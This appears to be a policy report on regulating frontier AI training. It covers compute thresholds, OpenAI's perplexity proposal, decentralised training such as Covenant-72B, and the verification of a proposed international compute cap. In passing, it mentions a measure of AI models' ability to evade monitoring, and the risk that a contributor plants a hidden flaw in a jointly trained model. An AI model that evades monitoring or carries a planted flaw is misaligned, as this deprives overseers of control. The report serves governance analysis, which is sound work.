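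Kaplan's own data, some of which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, show how much this later stage can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their basic training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 142.5. The gap between the OpenAI models overstates the effect of later training, because o1 also spends more time reasoning before it answers.

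Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's figures that nearly all of its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after basic training, apart from one larger model. Progress also sped up across the industry in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and notes that developers began turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at about that time. The timing suggests that these methods contributed, but their effect can't be separated from that of everything else that changed.

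### More computation for each answer

Users can make a trained model more capable by letting it work longer. It can reason at length, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or run as a team of agents that divide the task. All of this is inference, so it does not count towards any of the thresholds.

If the same 100-billion-parameter model writes a 500-token answer, it performs about 10^14 operations, which an H100 could complete in a quarter of a second. If it makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it performs about 10^18 operations, which would take the same chip about 42 minutes. The computation increases 10,000-fold with no change in the model or its legal status. A safety test with a small inference budget can therefore miss abilities that a richer user would find.

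### Lower thresholds, moving thresholds and tests

Legislatures could lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, but they would soon have to regulate runs that many ordinary companies could afford. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25, the EU's threshold, costs about $14 million, which is still too much for most start-ups and universities. But the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls sixfold a year, so a threshold that started at 10^26 and fell at the same rate would cover runs costing about $640,000 after three years.

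Others want a higher threshold. Frontier training computation has doubled about every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The disagreement is largely about what the threshold is for. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, because it has to rise to keep covering only the newest and largest models but fall to keep covering a particular dangerous ability.

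Existing laws allow for changes but do not make them automatic. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold, though Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, but they would then need figures that companies often keep secret. The law would also stop covering a model that could help someone make a weapon once rivals had trained bigger ones.

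Regulators could also test models to decide which ones to designate for oversight, as the EU already has the power to do. Testing can identify efficient and distilled models that need oversight even though they took little computation to train. But the results arrive only after training, when thieves may already have copied the model or its developer may have released the parameters. A regulator would also need to know that a small developer's model existed before asking for a test. Testing therefore works better as a second step after advance notice than as a replacement for it.

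### Rules for whole companies

Another approach is to regulate any company that does a lot of AI development, and apply the rules to all its models, including those it uses only internally. A regulator could identify such companies by their research spending or total chip use. The rules would then cover Anthropic, for example, even if its latest model took little computation to train.

The $500 million revenue test in the state laws applies only to companies that also have a model above 10^26 operations, so it is not a rule of this kind. Revenue is also a poor measure, because a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may have sold nothing yet, while a large retailer may exceed the limit without doing any frontier research. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design questions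 that California still has to work out.

Some of the information for a company-wide rule is becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide computing power between uses. SB 27, a Californian bill that a state senator introduced only on December 7, 2026, would go much further. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, it would limit the proportion of computing power that companies use for AI research and set a minimum for safety and security. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel research as something else, so inspectors would have to look at the work itself as well as the chip-hours.

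Rules that apply to companies also don't cover models trained without one. A training-compute threshold for models covers a training run by a loose group of volunteers, even if nobody is in a position to send the required notification.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure, called perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the average loss is:

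L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

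Under the proposal, each company would commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The main advantage over a compute threshold is that developers could not avoid the limits by using better algorithms, because a more efficient training run lowers the loss just as a bigger one does. Developers can also forecast the loss fairly well and measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it still gives early notice.

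Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. He gives three reasons, which oaoage summarises:

- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3.
- Developers can shift the figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test.
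- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first objection is well supported by the data. The third is a reasonable prediction, since companies would look for progress wherever the limit did not apply. Each company also measures loss with its own code and data, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism but still finds the measure useful, especially for following one company's models over time.

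Loss would probably be most useful if companies reported it alongside a computation figure. A regulator could then see when a model had become much better at prediction without a larger training run. The regulator would still need tests of the finished model to see the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan prefers a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

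### A threshold as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are meant to help regulators choose which models to examine first, not to identify dangerous ones. Regulators then use other evidence to decide what to do. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits this description well. So does SB 53, which Singer and colleagues see as a way to gather evidence about risks for later policy. Most of SB 53's duties involve publishing or reporting information, so covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage.

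That argument favours a low threshold, because a first filter can pass many harmless models on for a closer look but must not miss many important ones. If models that advance the frontier can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a 10^26 threshold can miss the models that California wanted to learn about. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is safer for now, particularly because the Commission can add models that fall below it, but it will also need review before long.

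### Is inference a usable lever?

Since inference now adds so much to what models can do, governments might try to regulate that computation too. This could work for very large AI deployments. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with the 100-billion-parameter model. A company that wanted a million agents, each producing 20 tokens a second, would need at least 10,000 such chips, and probably more because inference often runs less efficiently. Those 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts. A cloud provider would easily notice a customer that large, and a regulator could require the provider to report such customers.

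A single attacker needs far less hardware, because at one byte per parameter the model takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s. No rule based on quantity could distinguish those two chips from the millions doing ordinary work.

Large operators could also split inference across data centres much more easily than training, because separate copies of a model do not have to exchange updates. An operator that needed 10,000 H100s could rent fewer than 760 from each of 14 unconnected data centres, and no single bill would stand out.

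## How large a model can be trained over the open internet?

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is the largest model that volunteers and paid strangers have trained over the open internet without needing approval to join. It has about 72 billion parameters and took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, about 0.5% of the threshold in California and New York. Slow connections used to be the main obstacle to such runs, but new training methods have made them much less of a problem. Getting enough chips is now the harder part.

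### Why training normally needs fast links

In data parallelism, the ordinary way to train a model across many chips, the copies of the model have to stay identical. At each step, each group of chips calculates a correction for every parameter, and the groups have to average their corrections before any of them can start the next step. Chips inside a data centre exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

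A full set of corrections has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, so a full set takes up 145 GB at two bytes per number. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second (Mbps) takes 3.2 hours. Training took about 186,000 steps, so uploading a full set at every step would have taken 68 years for the uploads alone.

Larger models are harder to train over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over typical home connections. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a start-up that develops decentralised training, states that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

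### Train alone, then average

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. One round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own data. Site r ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵣ.
3. Each site calculates its total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and shares it.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the old shared parameters, and start the next round from the result.

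For R sites, the last step is:

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

Here α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the formula averages the sites' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality even with H = 500.

Training becomes less efficient as more sites take part, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that moving from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data centre, but nobody has tested this at anything like that scale.

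### Sending only the largest changes

Even one exchange every 30 steps would be slow if each site had to upload 145 GB. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe a method called SparseLoCo that shrinks each upload as well. A site sends only its largest changes, rounds them off heavily, and saves whatever it left out for later rounds. Saving the remainder is called error feedback. In each round, site r calculates:

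vᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ = the largest entries of vᵣ, rounded

new eᵣ = vᵣ − sᵣ

The site sends sᵣ and keeps eᵣ. The factor β, usually 0.95, makes old remainders fade slowly. Suppose one parameter changes by 1 unit each round, but the site sends only totals above 3 units. The stored total grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85 and then 3.71, so the site sends it in the fourth round. The site therefore eventually sends small but consistent changes, while random ones tend to cancel out.

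*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SparseLoCo compressed the updates more than 146-fold. SparseLoCo divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 numbers from each, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 bits for its position in the block, or 896 bits per block. An uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, which is 146 times as much. At the 16 bits assumed above, the ratio is only 73, and an update shrinks from 145 GB to about 2 GB.

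Covenant-72B took 6,190 rounds of 30 steps each. At 100 Mbps, a contributor's uploads would have taken:

| Method | Size of one upload | Time for one upload | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 145 GB | 3.2 hours | 68 years |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 145 GB | 3.2 hours | 2.3 years |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 2.7 minutes | 11 days |

In small experiments, the compression did little harm. Sarfi and colleagues trained models with 512 million parameters at eight sites that exchanged updates every 15 steps. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, against 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent about 30 times as much data. The researchers found that the stored remainders work much like DiLoCo's momentum.

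Results were worse with more sites and less frequent exchanges. With 32 sites and an exchange every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88, which was better than DiLoCo's 2.93 but considerably worse than the loss from ordinary training.

### The INTELLECT runs

INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, used DiLoCo with 100 training steps between exchanges and 8-bit updates. Up to 14 approved contributors, each with eight H100s, trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. They typically trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so their chips were computing about 82% of the time.

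In 2025, INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to improve an already trained 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet because contributors mostly generate answers and send back text, and they can use a version of the model that is several steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating answers took four times as much computing power as updating the model.

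Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they point out that general problems with reinforcement learning might explain this. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

### How Covenant-72B admitted and paid contributors

The start-up Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets" that pay people in tokens for different kinds of AI work. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, says the run began on September 12 and that anyone in the world could take part without approval. Newcomers opened online storage accounts and posted the locations and read keys on the blockchain so that others could download their updates.

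In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes on data assigned to them, then compressed and uploaded their updates. A validator, a participant who has deposited tokens and checks other people's work, ran quick tests on every update, such as checking whether the contributor had started from the current model. The validator also applied some of the updates to the model and measured how much each one reduced the model's loss on a small amount of text. These results and scores from earlier rounds determined who got paid and whose updates went into the model.

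To catch lazy contributors who might copy someone else's update, the validator tested each update on the data assigned to that contributor and on other data. An honest update should improve the model more on the assigned data, so a contributor whose update helped more on the other data got a negative score. The software also scaled updates to a similar size so that no single contributor could dominate the average.

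This is a sensible way to pay strangers for useful work. But it measures whether an update improves text prediction, so it might not catch a contributor who adds a hidden flaw to the model without making its predictions worse.

The validator saw only the compressed updates, so it could not count exactly how much data each contributor had processed. Covenant AI estimated the total, 1.1 trillion tokens, from the number of active contributors and the speed of the recommended hardware. The figure of 4.8 × 10^23 operations, calculated from that total, is therefore also an estimate, which would matter to a regulator trying to apply a compute threshold.

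### Twenty participants or seventy?

News reports credited the model to a crowd. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote of more than 70 independent contributors on commodity hardware. Lidin and colleagues give several figures that explain the number:

- At most 20 contributors' updates could go into the model in any round, and the average was 16.9.
- An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, including those the validator rejected.
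- At least 70 different accounts contributed at some point during the run.

The researchers consider 70 a minimum because an account can change hands. The number of independent owners could still be lower, since one company could register several accounts.

The term "commodity hardware" is misleading. Anyone could join, and the internet connections may have been ordinary, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, scarce Blackwell chips that remain off limits to China. Contributors needed such powerful servers because each had to hold a complete copy of the model. The parameters alone take up 145 GB, and training needs several times that for gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

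Other designs require less powerful hardware from each contributor. Pluralis splits the model between machines, so that each machine holds only some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This allows people to contribute consumer graphics cards. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used a network of volunteers to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

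The run used an average of 17 servers with eight chips each, or about 135 chips. At the efficiency assumed in earlier sections, 139 H100s could do the same computation in 100 days, and renting them at $2 a chip-hour would cost about $670,000. The run was impressive engineering, but a small company could rent as much hardware from one provider.

### Did the chips really compute for 94.5% of the time?

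Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. The chips therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing, a much larger share than in INTELLECT-1. This figure is not comparable with the 40% efficiency used in this report's other estimates, which is a share of the chips' peak speed.

The figure deserves some caution. Sarfi and colleagues describe the 70 seconds as a test measurement for a 70-billion-parameter model, on a machine that never exceeded 110 Mbps for uploads or 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB would take 145 seconds, and downloading the 19 other updates, about 38 GB, would take another ten minutes. If contributors had to finish the upload before starting the download, their chips would be computing only about 60% of the time.

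The timings would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, a unit eight times as large as megabits per second. In that case, contributors needed connections closer to a data centre's than a home's. Either way, the run shows that training over the internet can work at this scale, but it leaves some doubt about whether ordinary connections are fast enough.

### How good was the model?

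Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres: Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and K2, an open model from the LLM360 project. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
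| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Llama 2 scored higher on five of the seven tests in the full comparison but used about 75% more computation, so the two models performed roughly equally for the computation used. INTELLECT-1 scored far below both, partly because it was much smaller.

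This comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant AI had better public data to choose from than Meta had in 2023, which could hide some of the performance lost to the training method. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final training phase on higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. A fair test would train the same model on the same data with both methods, which would be expensive at this size. Matching Llama 2 was also a modest target by 2026, nearly three years after that model's release.

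### Who controlled the network?

Anyone with the hardware could contribute, but Covenant AI made the important decisions. It chose the model's design and the training data, and it changed the training schedule when fewer people took part than planned. Later it reduced the size of the shared updates when progress stalled. The official copies of the model came from a single validator, either the one with the largest deposit or the most trusted one. Covenant AI did the final fine-tuning outside the network.

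Bittensor also had people in charge. Its governance documents give the highest level of access to the system to a "triumvirate" of three people from the foundation behind it. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor because the network's governance contradicted its promise of decentralisation, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported. In the statement, quoted by index.vn, Dare accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping "effective control over the triumvirate" and making changes "without process and without consensus".

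Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, restricted its moderation rights and sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves replied on X the next day that he had no power to suspend those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

Both sides had money at stake. Covenant AI sold 37,000 of Bittensor's tokens, worth about $10.2 million, as it left, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. The token's price fell from about $337 to $262. In *The Bittensor Schism*, TAO Daily, which covers the network, asked whether Dare was a whistleblower or had cashed in at other holders' expense. Dare's statement is not enough to establish that Steeves cut off the payments.

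Whichever account is right, the triumvirate could change the software that everyone relied on, even though nobody needed its permission to contribute. A network that anyone can join may still let only a few people change its rules or payments, and contributors who have bought expensive servers are likely to follow the payments.

However, Covenant AI could not take its subnets with it. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reported that other participants were reviving all three from their open-source code within days. Steeves apologised for token holders' losses. A proposed upgrade would make subnet owners lock up tokens for a fixed period, making it harder for them to leave. The company had been essential to the Covenant-72B run, but others could maintain the software without it.

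### Large companies can use the same methods

Low-communication training cannot narrow the gap between open networks and large companies, because the companies benefit from it too. Google is already developing it further with *Decoupled DiLoCo*, in which groups of chips no longer have to wait for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back while the groups keep training.

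Splitting the chips into independent groups mainly helps with broken hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With ordinary training, the cluster did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the cluster into eight independent groups raised that to 88%, with similar test scores.

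The method also lets a company use spare chips wherever it has them, including older ones. In another experiment, quadrupling the number of groups for half of the computation cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show that the method works for frontier models. Google has also tested the method beyond a single site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

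Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects large developers to build bigger single sites first, but they could also train across distant sites. An open network that finds a better way of exchanging updates is therefore unlikely to keep its advantage for long, because large developers could use the same method.

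### The gap to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in five to five and a half years.

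More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but in July 2026 Sarfi and colleagues still called Covenant-72B the largest deployment of its kind.

The network may also have been further behind than it seemed. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the training run's 6,190 rounds, at about 21 minutes each, took 91 days, and 4.8 × 10^23 operations over that time averages only about 6 × 10^16 a second. At that speed the gap was nearly 5,000-fold, though part of it comes from Epoch AI's assumption that the frontier site would use faster 8-bit arithmetic.

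Epoch AI looks at two precedents for whether an open network could get enough chips to catch up. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

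Neither comparison is close. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulations are very different from AI training, and Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models. The Bitcoin figure does show that strangers will invest enormous sums if a network pays them well enough. But someone would have to fund those payments, and a company with that much money could train more efficiently by building an ordinary data centre.

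Larger runs would also bring new technical problems. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 3,600 servers with eight H100s each, even if spreading the work loses no efficiency. In Covenant-72B's design, every contributor downloads everyone else's updates. With 3,600 contributors and 2 GB updates, each would download over 7 terabytes per round, which would take about 32 hours at 500 Mbps. Engineers could avoid this by changing the design to average updates in groups or on a central server. Epoch AI is probably right that internet connections will not prevent much larger runs and that open networks are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

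Open networks do not have to catch up with the leading companies to matter. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then in three years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will require slightly less compute than Covenant-72B used. An open network could then reproduce today's frontier abilities without growing, provided that its developers had the same algorithms and data as the leading companies.

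## Could a legal limit on large training runs be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce a limit on training runs in large data centres if the United States and China both wanted one and let inspectors in. Runs spread over many small sites would be much harder to police, and would matter more under a lower limit. As of December 2026, no such international limit existed.

Current laws use compute thresholds to determine which developers must report and take precautions. A limit would go further by banning training runs above a set amount of computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium of this kind, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improved, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)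 called its version a "Compute Pause Button". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It is a good test case because a looser limit would need many of the same checks, but with more room for error.

### A ban above 10^24 operations

The four main contributors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They believe developers are not on track to make such a system safe and that it could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

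| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report the code, data and expected computation beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

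The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would exceed the ban's threshold sixfold. Covenant-72B, the volunteer-trained model, would have been legal only with the inspectors' approval.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations, slightly below what developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody can say in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They also want to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments would also have to police how people use finished models, which would be far more intrusive.

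A ban on training is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are, so countries would have to place every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. An unregistered cluster of that size, running 8-bit operations at half its peak speed, could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

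The most controversial part of the proposal is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year and less than one after three. At the sixfold rate in Epoch AI's later estimate, it would take less than one after two years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as wrong even if it were possible. They would instead restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and decentralised methods that could produce superintelligence outside monitored sites. SparseLoCo, the compression method behind Covenant-72B, might well be in the last category.

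This reasoning is consistent, but it means that the agreement depends on suppressing ideas, which are much harder to control than chips.

### Who would enforce it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the register of chips, approve methods and coordinate inspections. The body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

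Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If somebody produced credible evidence of a hidden site, the Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

This procedure has a serious weakness. The Council acts only by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, but neither could count on being able to inspect the other, which is the inspection it would care about most.

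Punishments would start with sanctions and visa bans. The draft allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and other members would be asked not to treat these as acts of aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly would strengthen deterrence. That is plausible for a small country with one illegal data centre. A strike on American or Chinese soil would risk nuclear war, so the two main members would have to rely mostly on each other's continued interest in the deal. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

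### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is and rule out large amounts of undeclared computing. A cheat will exploit the weaker check, so even very good monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if a country can hide another one.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
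|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small or well-hidden sites, and what any site is computing |
| Electricity data | Sites of a similar size | Small sites, and the difference between AI and other heavy computing |
| Chip accounting | Chips that a manufacturer sold but no owner declared | Smuggled chips and chips with poor records |
| Inspections | Whether a suspected building contains chips, and roughly how many | Buildings that nobody suspects |
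| Monitoring devices inside data centres | Work that does not match the owner's declaration | Undeclared data centres, and small amounts of extra work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | Projects with a few loyal staff |
| Intelligence agencies | Violations of any kind, even without the other country's help | Whatever good counter-intelligence protects |

Satellites can miss a data centre that is big enough to break the 10^24 limit. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their own figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in 12 days and 100 could reach it in 117.

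Electricity data have the same gap. A 100-chip site draws about 130 kilowatts, which is normal for a commercial building. Even at large sites, inspectors can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Inspectors would have to visit sites in person. Scher and colleagues suggest they might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use as much power as a big data centre.

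For smaller sites, the best method is to count chips. Officials would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and server companies and compare them with what owners declare. Baker and colleagues also propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Most AI chips are in relatively few buildings, so a count could cover most of the world's computing power quickly, but the last few per cent would take much longer. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to register everything, but according to its appendix, they would probably not finish with the 16-chip clusters until the second year.

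Smuggled chips are a bigger problem for this method. Scher and colleagues estimate that China has between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled H100s. Even the lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips, each too small to require registration. Investigators could at least use sales records to identify which resellers to question.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they could check what it computes by repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and declares the code and data it used in between. Inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy, repeat the training on chips they trust and check that they get nearly the same result. The developer would control what inspectors took away, so that they could report the result of the check but not copy the model. Baker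 and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

Repeating the declared work does not reveal whether the chips also did something else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors could use power sensors to estimate how much the chips computed in total, then subtract the declared work. They could also install network taps inside the data centre to record a random sample of the data passing between servers. These taps would not monitor the public internet. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. Taps also can't read encrypted data without the key.

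Enforcing a low limit requires more precision than these methods may be able to give. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors could account for that work only to within 10%, a run of 10^24 operations could go undetected every month. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips working for several months, and say that sensors suit situations where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern. Their methods therefore fit a limit like 10^26 much better than the lower one in the draft agreement.

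Scher and colleagues would deal with this by keeping inspectors on site and switching off any chips whose use nobody could verify. One precedent for on-site inspectors is the US nuclear regulator, which stations two at every commercial nuclear power plant. They also suggest slowing the links between chips so that a cluster could run models but not train them, though low-communication training has made this less effective.

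Mechanisms inside the chips would be more precise but are still immature. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both built-in features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Governments could start gathering information from workers much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper 1,254, not counting most of the people who build and maintain data centres. Inspectors could interview these workers regularly, and other countries could offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Workers could also expose attempts to evade other checks. If a country built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees could report the project. It is hard to say how reliable this method is, because a government can choose loyal staff and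 watch them closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer who could report it.

### When a run has no single site

Distributed and decentralised training make a limit harder to enforce because there may be no large site to find. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training makes it easier to split a run among several cloud companies, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to prevent this.

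Stopping the run would also be harder than cutting the power to one data centre. Kryś and colleagues point out that when some computers in a fully peer-to-peer network are shut down, the rest can reorganise, carry on and accept replacements. Covenant-72B was not fully peer-to-peer, since it relied on a company and on one validator's copy of the model. Police who found that company could have disrupted the run considerably.

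A banned run remains illegal if its chips are spread out, because the draft agreement counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. The ban is hard to enforce on such a run because the chips are difficult to find.

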